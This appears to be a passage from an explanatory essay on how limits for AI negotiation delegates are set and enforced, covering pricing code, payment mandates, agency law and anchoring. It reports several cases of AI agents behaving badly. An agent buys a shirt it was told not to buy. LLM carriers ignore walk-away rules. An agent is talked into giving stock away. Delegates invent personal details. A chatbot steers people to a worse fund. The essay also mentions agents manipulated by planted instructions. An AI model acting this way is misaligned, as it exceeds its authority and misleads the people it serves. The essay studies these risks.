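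Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi quote, describes a related trade-off. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but found that this training had contributed to dishonest behavior and dropped it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was more honest, but it was also "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating good deals. Opus 4.7's perfect record in TERMS-Bench may therefore not carry over to Opus 4.8, and a principal who upgrades to a newer model should test again whether it keeps to the mandate.

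## Limits enforced outside the model: code, payment mandates and agency law

The guard Liu tried let a language model choose every price and blocked only the forbidden ones. In a stricter design, a fixed program calculates each offer and decides when to accept, and the model only puts the decision into words.

### A program that sets the price

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed such a system for freight brokers. A broker finds a trucking company, called a carrier, to move a customer's goods, and earns more when it pays the carrier less. For each load, the broker's pricing software supplies a minimum rate, a target and a maximum, which is a hard ceiling.

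The talks last up to ten rounds. The program starts near the minimum and moves toward the target:

offer in round *t* = minimum + (target − minimum) × (*t*/10)^(1/β)

The number β determines whether the program concedes early or late. It equals 3 divided by the gap between minimum and target, measured as a percentage of the minimum.

Suppose a load has a minimum of $2,000, a target of $2,150 and a ceiling of $2,300. The gap is 7.5%, so β is 0.4 and the exponent is 2.5. In round 5 the program offers

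2,000 + 150 × 0.5^2.5 = $2,026.52.

It accepts a carrier's rate only if that rate is no higher than its own offer for the round, so it would take $2,020 and refuse $2,050. The table compares this load with two others that have the same minimum.

| Target | Gap | β | Offer in round 5 | Share of the gap conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,020 | 1% | 3 | $2,015.87 | 79% |
| $2,060 | 3% | 1 | $2,030.00 | 50% |
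| $2,150 | 7.5% | 0.4 | $2,026.52 | 18% |

When there is little to save, the program concedes quickly so as not to lose the truck. When there is more, it holds out.

The $2,300 ceiling hardly matters in this example, because the program won't offer more than its lower target, which the carrier can't see. A carrier that needs $2,200 gets no deal unless the pricing software raises the target, even though the broker would rather pay $2,200 than lose the load.

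Targets sometimes change during talks. When diesel futures rose 14% in one day during the 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, brokers had to revise rates they were already negotiating. If the target falls, the formula may produce a lower offer than the last one. Carriers take that as a sign of bad faith, so the program never lowers an offer. If it has reached about $2,115 in round 9 and the target drops to $2,100, it stays at $2,115. The program held its offer this way in 3.2% of its negotiations in the main test, and only 29.7% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall.

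### How the program compared with a language model

Nguyen and colleagues ran 115,125 simulated negotiations over invented loads. In 105,000 of them, five pricing formulas faced five kinds of scripted carrier. The adaptive formula made the fewest deals. Its deals saved an average of 69% of the gap between the ceiling and the minimum. If a failed negotiation counts as saving nothing, it saved 45% of that gap per load, while the four simpler formulas saved 46% to 48%. Its main advantage was that it never withdrew an offer, which was also true of one of the simpler formulas.

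Nguyen and colleagues then compared the program with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model that chose its own prices. The model's prompt included the minimum, target and maximum, and an instruction never to exceed the maximum.

| | Pricing program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average saving on each deal | 69% | 64% |
| Withdrawn offers per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |
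| Deals with the most stubborn carriers | 4.4% | 32.9% |

The overall difference in deals could be due to chance, but the difference in savings is too large to be. When failures count as zero savings, both designs saved about 45% per load, so the broker lost little money by taking control of prices away from this model. A frontier model might have bargained better. The model's withdrawn offers partly reflect its prompt, which didn't tell it to avoid them. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often the model broke its ceiling, so the two designs can't be compared on the hard limit itself.

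The carrier can't persuade the program because the program doesn't read the carrier's messages. It uses only the round number, the pricing software's figures and the rate the carrier is asking, and a sad story or a planted instruction changes none of these. This is inferred from the design, since Nguyen and colleagues ran no attacks.

Some component still has to extract the rate from the carrier's message. If a language model does this, it might read "2,050 plus fuel" as 2,050, and the program would then accept a higher price than the one it checked. The experiments don't settle how serious this problem is. Even when the carriers were language models, the broker replied with fixed templates.

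A carrier can also do well by waiting, because the offers rise with time whatever the carrier does. The broker saved 81% of the range against cooperative carriers, but only 67% against carriers that barely moved until the last rounds. Rani's prediction programs recovered buyers' limits from a formula in the same family, so a regular carrier could learn roughly where the broker's offers stop.

In the last 6,750 negotiations, language models played the carriers. Their prompts included a lowest acceptable rate and a rule for when to walk away. Stubborn carriers made a deal 52.9% of the time when played by models, compared with 4.4% when scripted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes ignored their instructions to walk away. If so, a limit in a prompt was again less binding than the same limit in code.

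### Suppliers that nobody can argue with

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets the seller's limit in code. It tests an AI agent that starts with 100,000 yuan and runs online stores for a simulated year, buying stock from 576 suppliers. Fan and colleagues argue that a supplier played entirely by a language model would remain "persuadable", so an eloquent buyer could talk it below its own floor and the test would reward manipulation more than business sense. They did not measure how often this would happen.

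Each supplier is therefore a pricing program with a language model that writes its messages. One supplier, Ridge Express, quotes 149.81 yuan for an item that sells for about 200. Its floor is 101.27 yuan, and no buyer can argue the price below that.

Ordinary code also checks what the supplier's model writes. A sale goes through only if its price matches the program's current quote to within 0.005 yuan, so a model that mistakenly agrees to 95 yuan can't complete the sale. The buyer's offers are in a fixed format that code can read reliably.

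Language and money are separate except where software infers consent from a conversation. Some suppliers, for example, sell a membership, and a classifier judges from the buyer's words whether it has agreed to join. If the classifier decides that it has, the buyer pays 1,000 yuan.

A program that ignores the other side's wording may still respond to its offers. In E-Commerce Bench, suppliers become firmer when a buyer concedes quickly. A buyer can also learn from repeat purchases that an honest supplier's floor is no higher than the lowest price it has accepted, since it never sells below that floor. Yet 16 of the 18 models that Fan and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of bringing prices down over 8,647 repeat purchases.

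A firm price limit also doesn't control what the supplier delivers. The roster includes 152 dishonest suppliers, some of which deliver only 60% to 70% of an order. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 120 yuan per item orders 40 items at 110 yuan each and receives 26. The order met the limit, but each item received cost about 169 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money in the test but ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraud.

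### What a shopper signs

The freight program enforces the limit inside its owner's system, while a payment mandate lets other companies check the limit just before money changes hands.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that Google created for purchases by AI agents. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers for at most $200. The agent turns the request into two documents. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable items, the quantity and the permitted shops. The payment mandate specifies who may receive money and how much, and it can also restrict the payment method, the dates and the total over several purchases.

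The user reads both documents on a screen controlled by ordinary software, confirms their identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs. The language model can't alter the documents after that. In the example, the mandates expire after an hour, which reduces the chance that the user's reservation value changes while they are in force.

The agent can now shop alone. When it finds the sneakers for $199, the shop signs a description of the sale, and the agent signs documents tying the user's mandates to that sale. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* then gives each company something to check:

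- The shop confirms that the items and the seller match the checkout mandate.
- The user's digital wallet, or whoever else holds the payment details, confirms that the price and the recipient match the payment mandate before it releases those details.
- The shop's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this sale.

Ordinary code has to make all of these checks. The wallet must refuse a $201 payment, whatever the shop has led the agent to believe. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such manipulation. They treat every AI agent as a potential attacker and aim only to limit the damage.

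The price range applies to each purchase, so a manipulated agent that used one mandate five times could spend $1,000 under a $200 limit. AP2 forbids this reuse and suggests that ordinary code should control the agent's signature. Wallets and payment processors may reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so preventing reuse still depends partly on software on the agent's side.

AP2 now does more to keep the user's budget secret from the shop. In an earlier version, the shop received the user's request in plain language, including the budget. In one example, a user wants a green jacket and will pay up to 20% more for it, and the shop's agent responds with a higher price. The designers present this as a sale that would otherwise not have happened, which may be true, but the request also reveals exactly how much extra the shop can charge. In the newer version, the price range is in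 the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment processor. The shop doesn't need to see it unless it processes its own payments.

### Purchases that pass every check

A $199 pair of sneakers satisfies the mandate even if another permitted shop sells the same pair for $140. If the user lists two acceptable styles, a shop can steer the agent toward the more expensive one. Wagman's imagined vacation, with nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend, could also satisfy a mandate that set only a budget and a list of sellers.

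AP2 has no standard constraint for refunds or baggage. Others can add new constraints, but a company whose software doesn't recognize one must treat the check as failed, and can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. A user who insists on a refundable ticket may therefore get more protection, but will have to answer more approval requests until the airlines' software supports that constraint.

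Other unwanted purchases go through without anyone asking for a mandate, so its limit can't stop them. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access and ships the shirt, because the instruction not to buy exists only in the AI company's records.

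The Fortune article proposes that the AI company turn each request into limits that other systems can enforce. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The user would approve a document with these limits before the agent starts. This would close the gap if the shop refuses agents without such a document.

### Who pays

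If a wallet releases $201 against a $200 mandate, the signed documents show which check failed. They help much less with the $199 sneakers, because every company did what it was supposed to. The earlier version of AP2 lists the evidence for several such disputes but leaves each payment network to write its own liability rules. The newer version explains how to verify the signed documents in a dispute, but not how to use them to resolve it.

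By late 2026 there were opposing views on who is responsible for what AI agents do with customers' money. Wells Fargo told its customers that they are responsible (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Five days earlier, at a banking conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) adds that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, and that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky".

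Wagman suggests putting the loss on whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chip cards, making whoever had not adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit-card losses. Under that principle, a wallet provider would pay if its wallet failed to check a signed limit, and an AI company would pay if its model misread a clear instruction. Wells Fargo's position gives customers a reason to set tight limits, but it does little to make AI companies build better agents. Wagman doubts that the industry will agree on a rule by itself, because each company would prefer the loss to fall on another.

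The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, deals mainly with evidence. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would have the government's standards institute identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. According to the Fortune article, it would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the shop's order and the card charge.

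### When a private limit doesn't count

Suppose the bicycle seller's delegate has a floor of 100 but accepts 90 because of a fault in the code. The seller will want to argue that the delegate had no authority to sell below 100. In many legal systems, including those of England and the United States, the seller may still be bound by the sale.

A delegate has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted. It has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead the counterparty to reasonably believe that the delegate may act. Either kind can bind the principal. If the seller's advertisement tells buyers to agree a price with the assistant, a buyer who has never heard of the floor can probably insist on 90. The floor would matter if the buyer knew about it, or if the price were so low that no sensible buyer would think the seller had approved it. A buyer who got the price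 by planting an instruction in a message would also struggle to claim they honestly believed the assistant had authority to agree to it.

American rules on debit cards and bank transfers are similar. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable for any spending beyond what they allowed, until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the card. The commentary refers to people such as relatives and co-workers, so it doesn't clearly cover an AI agent.

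States apply the same idea to treaties. Sometimes a representative breaks a specific restriction on the power to bind the state. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the state can use that breach to escape the treaty only if it notified the other negotiating states of the restriction before the representative gave consent. If a government privately forbids its envoy to accept a cheese tariff below 5%, and the envoy signs a binding treaty at 3%, the government can't rely on the private instruction. Article 47 matters most for agreements that bind on signature, because a government can refuse to ratify a treaty that still needs ratification.

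Under these rules, a principal benefits from disclosing a limit, which suits a committed limit but not a protective one. The principal can still disclose the procedure that enforces a protective limit and keep the number private. The seller might announce that no sale is final until a separate program confirms it. A buyer who has read this can't reasonably treat the delegate's word as final, but still doesn't know that the floor is 100. AP2 could have a similar effect, since a shop that completes a sale without asking for the required mandate can't easily argue that it trusted the agent.

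Little of this is settled for AI delegates. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms, but it doesn't cover what happens when a program exceeds a private instruction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But it based the decision on a careless false statement, not on apparent authority, and its rulings don't bind other courts.

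A court might also decide that an AI system is a tool, not a legal agent. That could leave the principal worse off, because a sale made with a tool looks like the principal's own act. Article 47 is only an analogy for private sales, and its drafters were thinking of human envoys.

A principal therefore has good reason to prevent an unauthorized acceptance instead of arguing about it later. The freight broker can be confident that its program will not agree to $2,301, as long as the code works and carriers have no other way to close a deal. But the code doesn't establish whether $2,150 was a good price, since the carrier might have taken $2,040, or whether $2,300 was a sensible ceiling. If the load was worth only $2,100 to the broker, the program would still allow any price up to $2,300.

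## How the limit itself is set, and who can influence it

A counterparty who can't get past a hard limit can try to influence the principal before the principal sets it. American officials did something like this when they approached EU governments one at a time, and the bicycle buyer does it by telling the seller that the frame is cracked. If that is a lie, the seller may have a legal claim. But the buyer could also truthfully mention that a neighbor's bicycle sold for 70, or ask whether the seller would consider 60. The delegate will enforce whatever floor the seller then sets.

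### Can an irrelevant number change a reservation value?

People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just considered, an effect called anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether anchoring also affects what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy the product. On average, students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

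Another of their experiments concerned sellers' limits. People heard an unpleasant sound and then said whether they would, hypothetically, listen to it again for 10 cents or, in a second group, for 50 cents. Everyone then named the least they would really accept. These minimums averaged about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. If the listeners had given their minimums to delegates as floors, a typical delegate for the 10-cent group would have accepted an offer of 50 cents, while one for the 50-cent group would have rejected it.

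The answers looked sensible in other ways. People wanted more money for longer sounds, and nearly all the students valued the better of two wines more highly. So a principal whose floor has shifted might notice nothing wrong. The principal may not have had a definite reservation value before the question, in which case the limit protects a figure that the question helped to create.

Later results vary a lot. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the sound experiment and found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked a large group whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price they knew was random, and that price had no clear effect on the lowest price they would accept.

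Bergman and colleagues (2010), however, reproduced the original result, though the effect was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) combined earlier experiments with new ones and judged the effect generally robust. Irrelevant numbers probably shift some reservation values, but usually by much less than they did for the keyboard.

A real counterparty can try to influence the limit with a number that seems relevant, such as an asking price. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents visit a house and read a ten-page packet about it. The packets differed only in the asking price, which the researchers had made up, and figures that depended on it. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 appraised the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 appraised it at about $75,200.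 The difference in appraisals was 41% of the difference in asking prices. The lowest offer the agents said they would accept as the seller was also higher when the asking price was higher. Few agents listed the asking price among their main considerations. They weren't necessarily wrong to use it, because an asking price is usually some evidence of a house's value.

Opening offers also influence the final price. In a meta-analysis of negotiation experiments, Orr and Guthrie (2006) found a correlation of about 0.5 between them. A hard limit helps counter this influence, because an offer that arrives after the principal has fixed the limit can't change it. To influence the limit, the counterparty has to reach the principal with a number earlier, for example through an advertisement or a published price list.

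People resist anchors better when they have another reference point. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) found that the advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the other negotiator focused on their own target or on the first party's alternatives. In field experiments by Alevy, Landry and List (2015), anchors affected some inexperienced consumers but not experienced ones. The bicycle seller with a standing offer of 100 from a shop should be fairly safe from anchoring. Someone selling their medical records, or bargaining over a community's right to clean air, is easier to influence because they have no such offer for comparison.

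### From a short interview to a mandate

Most people will probably talk to a program for a few minutes and let it write their AI delegate's mandate, rather than write out thresholds and a list of secrets themselves. In Project Deal, Claude asked each participant what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. The answers became the delegate's prompt.

Some participants asked for tough bargaining, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the instructions seemed to add only about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid.

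The prices people stated in the interview therefore seem to have mattered more than the style they asked for. The evidence is only suggestive, because the asking prices were not assigned at random and people who asked for more may have owned better things. But if it is right, a counterparty who wants to influence someone else's delegate would do better to try to influence those prices than the style.

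The delegates had little other information. One participant's delegate announced in its first message that it had up to $100 for the right bicycle. Everyone in the market had the same $100 budget, so this revealed little, but it encouraged sellers to treat the budget as the buyer's reservation value, which it is not. Another participant wanted coworkers to see them as nice and "not a haggler", which a price floor cannot express. Delegates also made up details to fill gaps. One, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologized for replying late and said it had been moving into a new home.

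Participants' later opinions would have been a poor guide for correcting their mandates. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could be due to chance.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much a delegate learns from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent roughly five minutes chatting with Claude about what they liked to read. Their delegates then traded the books. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the delegate's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs.

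Ten books make 45 pairs. Random guessing would rank 22 or 23 of them correctly, and the delegates got about 27. Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for a hard limit. If a reader tells the delegate never to accept a book they would like less than the one they brought, the delegate has to make this kind of comparison, and it would be wrong almost four times in ten if its mistakes were spread evenly. Its mistakes are probably more common between books the reader likes about equally, which are harder to rank and matter less.

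The delegates traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mainly because that information was incomplete. Anthropic also reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

Both projects suggest the interview is a weak point even when everyone means well, but neither tested what happens when someone tries to distort it. The participants were colleagues trading with one another, and Anthropic says it didn't make the Project Deal market especially adversarial. A company that deals with thousands of delegates would have more reason to influence what their principals say in such interviews.

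### When the adviser has an interest

A bank or shop may supply the assistant that helps a customer decide what to ask for. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same stock index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference.

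These people were choosing a product, but someone who lets a seller's assistant suggest a spending limit for their delegate is in much the same position, and a warning label may not help them either.

Even an adviser with nothing to gain can shape a decision without the principal noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four of the analytical decisions had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip, and they chose the agent's answer 86% of the time. The agent's lean also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

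The agent also favored one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random. This had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But its leanings on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An adviser might therefore shift a principal's limit without suggesting a number. When someone sets a floor for a house, the adviser can help choose which recent sales to compare, how much to deduct for the roof, and whether to expect prices to fall.

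In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. The paper contrasts this with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. A payment system that requires the user to read and sign a mandate relies on a similar assumption. The signature proves that the user approved the limit, but the user may have adopted the assistant's opinion without realizing it.

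The company that trained the model also has an influence. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The training changed which groups the model gave priority to when ranking a company's stakeholders. It also made the model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to.

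Park borrows economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A board that asks such a model how to weigh wages against dividends keeps formal authority over its mandate, but some of the real authority passes to the developer, and the board can't recover it by rewording the prompt.

### Three issues and one job offer

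Setting a limit is harder when a deal has several parts. Suppose someone's delegate is negotiating a job offer that covers pay, working hours and job title. The candidate scores each from 0 to 10 and gives them weights of 5, 3 and 2. The value of an offer is then

5 × pay + 3 × hours + 2 × title,

which ranges from 0 to 100. The candidate's current job is worth 50, so that is the value of no deal.

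The candidate might tell the delegate to accept nothing below 4 on any issue. This limit allows an offer of (4, 4, 4), which is worth only 40. It also forbids (9, 8, 2), an offer with excellent pay, good hours and a dull title, which is worth 45 + 24 + 4 = 73.

Raising the floors stops the delegate from accepting offers worse than the current job, but makes it reject more offers that are better. With whole-number scores, there are 1,331 possible offers, of which 653 are better than the current job, 653 are worse and 25 are equally good. The table shows how many mistakes each rule allows.

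| Rule in the mandate | Worse offers it allows | Better offers it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 on every issue | 16 | 330 |
| At least 5 on every issue | 0 | 438 |
| At least 50 in total | 0 | 0 |

Floors of 4 rule out about half of the offers the candidate should want. Floors of 5 rule out every bad offer, but also two-thirds of the good ones. A floor on the total rules out every bad offer and none of the good ones, as long as the candidate has supplied the right numbers.

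The candidate has to know how much each issue matters compared with the others, how to score every possible outcome, and what the current job is worth on the same scale. An interview that ranks 61% of pairs of books correctly is unlikely to supply all of that information. The formula also assumes that the value of one issue doesn't depend on the others, which may be false if long hours are tolerable only when the pay is high.

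Even with a floor on the total, small errors in the weights can lead the delegate to accept a bad offer. An employer can hand out grand job titles for almost nothing, so it has good reason to tell candidates that titles matter a lot for their careers. Suppose this persuades the candidate to move one point of weight from pay to title, which makes the weights 4, 3 and 3. The delegate will now accept (0, 7, 10), with the lowest pay, good hours and the grandest title, because it calculates a total of 51. By the candidate's original weights, the offer is worth 41, only one point more than (4, 4, 4).

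The employer could also try to lower the value the candidate places on no deal. If it convinces the candidate that their present company is about to cut staff, the candidate may lower the value of staying from 50 to 35, which makes (4, 4, 4) acceptable. The employer's claim may be manipulation or useful news, and the delegate can't tell which because it sees only the new number.

The candidate could guard against some of these errors by testing the weights on complete offers. Few people can say whether pay matters 1.3 or 2.5 times as much as a title, but asking the candidate whether they would leave their job for the lowest pay and the grandest title would probably reveal a mistake in the weights. The mandate can also combine a floor on the total score with a separate floor on any issue where a very low score would be unacceptable however good the rest of the offer was. For example, a candidate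 who can't pay the rent below a certain salary needs a floor on salary.

### Limits in words

Some red lines aren't numerical. The candidate might tell the delegate to refuse any job that involves weapons. This clearly excludes a missile factory, but it's less clear whether it excludes a company that makes radar, or one that sells payroll software to a defense ministry.

The economic theory of incomplete contracts starts from the premise that no contract can cover everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990) asked who gets the power to decide in cases that a contract leaves out, and called this power residual control. They studied companies and the ownership of assets, but a mandate also has to give someone this power.

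If the delegate decides whether payroll software counts as forbidden, the employer can try to sway the delegate, for example by describing the job as "public-sector finance" and leaving out the customer's name. If the candidate decides, the employer can try to persuade the candidate instead, and the delegate will have to interrupt the candidate often. Treating every unclear case as forbidden removes both opportunities but rules out some jobs the candidate would have been happy to take.

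A wrong reading by the delegate may bind the candidate, just as a sale below a private floor can bind a seller, and language models add some uncertainty. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which AI agents set prices in a simulated market. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. This suggests that two versions of a limit that mean the same to the principal might have different effects, although the agents in the experiment weren't interpreting a red line. Before the talks, a careful principal could write a dozen borderline cases, check how the delegate classifies them, and put the answers in the mandate as examples, which would give the employer less to argue about.

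### Bargains over values

People can also trade because they disagree about morality. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that both parties believe make the world better. Suppose one person cares most about animal suffering and another cares most about global poverty. The first could donate to a poverty charity if the second stops eating meat. Each gives up something they consider less important than what they get in return.

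Ord points out that such trades require each party to trust that the other will keep the promise and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Someone who already planned to stop eating meat could sell the change to a person who doesn't know about the plan. Here the counterparty controls the facts that determine the reservation value. Unlike the bicycle seller, who can phone the shop to check its offer, the donor can't easily check what a stranger would have eaten.

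The formula for the job offer may not work at all for such bargains, because it assumes that a large enough gain on one issue makes up for a loss on any other. Many people reject this assumption for things they hold sacred. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) had people judge a hospital administrator who must choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a lot of money. Participants thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who then saved the child. A principal with such a value might be offended by being asked for its weight, and an interviewer who insists on a number may get a meaningless one.

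Offering compensation for a concession can backfire when people consider the disputed issue sacred. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required painful compromises. Among people who considered the issue sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Adding a symbolic concession by the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced both.

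A principal like this can reasonably set a separate floor on one issue. If the third score in the job example represented a religious duty, a mandate that forbids (9, 8, 2) might match the principal's wishes exactly, and the figure of 73 would be wrong.

But some people who say they would never trade a value are willing to. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) found that people often gave up an absolute rule when they had to think of exceptions, or when the harm was small or unlikely. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) found that negotiators who considered an issue sacred reached more impasses when they had a strong alternative to a deal than when they had a weak one. The second result suggests that some sacred limits depend on how good the negotiator's alternative is.

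A statement such as "we will never accept this" might express a true reservation value, a first reaction that the principal would revise after ten minutes' thought, or a deliberate exaggeration, since principals often have strategic reasons to tighten their limits. An interviewer could ask about exceptions to find out which it is, but a clever counterparty would ask the same questions to weaken the limit.

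Principals can also change their moral views for good reasons. A foundation that opposes genetically modified crops might forbid its delegate to accept any agreement that permits them. New evidence might later convince the board that one such crop is safe and would prevent many cases of blindness. If the limit is irrevocable, the delegate must still refuse any agreement that permits that crop. A mistaken view can also make a limit too loose. A board that believes fish feel no pain might let its delegate trade away every protection for them, and a later change of mind won't undo a permanent agreement.

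### Deciding beforehand or during the talks

The usual reply to these worries is that a limit set calmly before the talks is harder to manipulate than a judgment made during them. Beforehand, the principal can take a week, ask several advisers and look up other prices, whereas during the talks the counterparty has much more control over what the principal hears and how long the principal has to answer.

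People make poor judgments while bidding. Lee and Malmendier (2011), in *The Bidder's Curse*, studied eBay auctions of a board game that other sellers on the site offered at a fixed price. In 42% of the auctions, the winner paid more than the fixed price. Some of these buyers may have preferred the auction listing because, for example, the seller was more reliable. But a bidder who had first looked up the fixed price and made it a hard limit could not have overpaid in this way.

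AI delegates can also concede too much when they have to rely on their own judgment. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a shop that an AI agent ran in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A price floor set in code at the cost of each item would have prevented this, however persuasive the journalists were.

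The argument for deciding beforehand is strongest when the principal sets the limit before the counterparty knows who the principal is. The bicycle buyer can't mislead a seller they haven't found yet. Large companies differ because they can advertise to everyone, and their prices and assistants may reach most customers before any particular sale. Bad experiences may also carry over from one negotiation to the next, as they did for the people who became more willing to authorize lying after facing a tough machine.

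But a limit set before the talks uses older information. If an outdated floor lets the bicycle go for 105 when the shop would now pay 120, the seller loses 15. If this happens in one sale out of five, the average loss is 3 per sale. A seller who decides during the talks will take account of the shop's new offer but may be open to persuasion. If the buyer persuades the seller to accept 30 less than the shop would pay in more than 10% of sales, deciding late costs more than the fixed floor.

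The balance therefore depends on how quickly the reservation value changes and how easily the counterparty can mislead the principal. In a one-afternoon negotiation over printer paper, the value hardly changes, so a fixed limit has almost no downside. An agreement about the treatment of animals might last fifty years, and the principal could learn a lot in that time.

A principal can use different methods for different changes to a limit. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes AI assistants that act under a standing mandate which the user can revoke at any time. A protective limit could work similarly, but with stricter rules for lowering it than for raising it. The seller could raise the floor at once when the shop improves its offer, while lowering it would take a day or require evidence that didn't come from the buyer. A buyer usually gains from a lower floor,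 so the delay would apply to the changes the buyer has most reason to seek. The software would also have to send each change to the delegate immediately, because some delegates in Liu's tests kept bargaining under the old limit.

Under this arrangement, the seller will lose some sales while waiting to lower the floor, and a competitor of the buyer might plant false news to get the floor raised. The arrangement also works poorly with a committed limit, because a buyer who knows the floor can fall tomorrow has a reason to wait.

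Factual claims are easier to check independently than moral ones. A seller who hears that the frame is cracked can take the bicycle to a mechanic before lowering the floor. The foundation can ask other scientists whether the crop is safe, but nobody can test in the same way how much the suffering of fish should count. If a counterparty offers the board a new moral argument, the board has to judge it on its merits, and the argument isn't wrong just because the counterparty would profit from it. The board could ask people who disagree with the counterparty to reply, and wait some months before changing the mandate.
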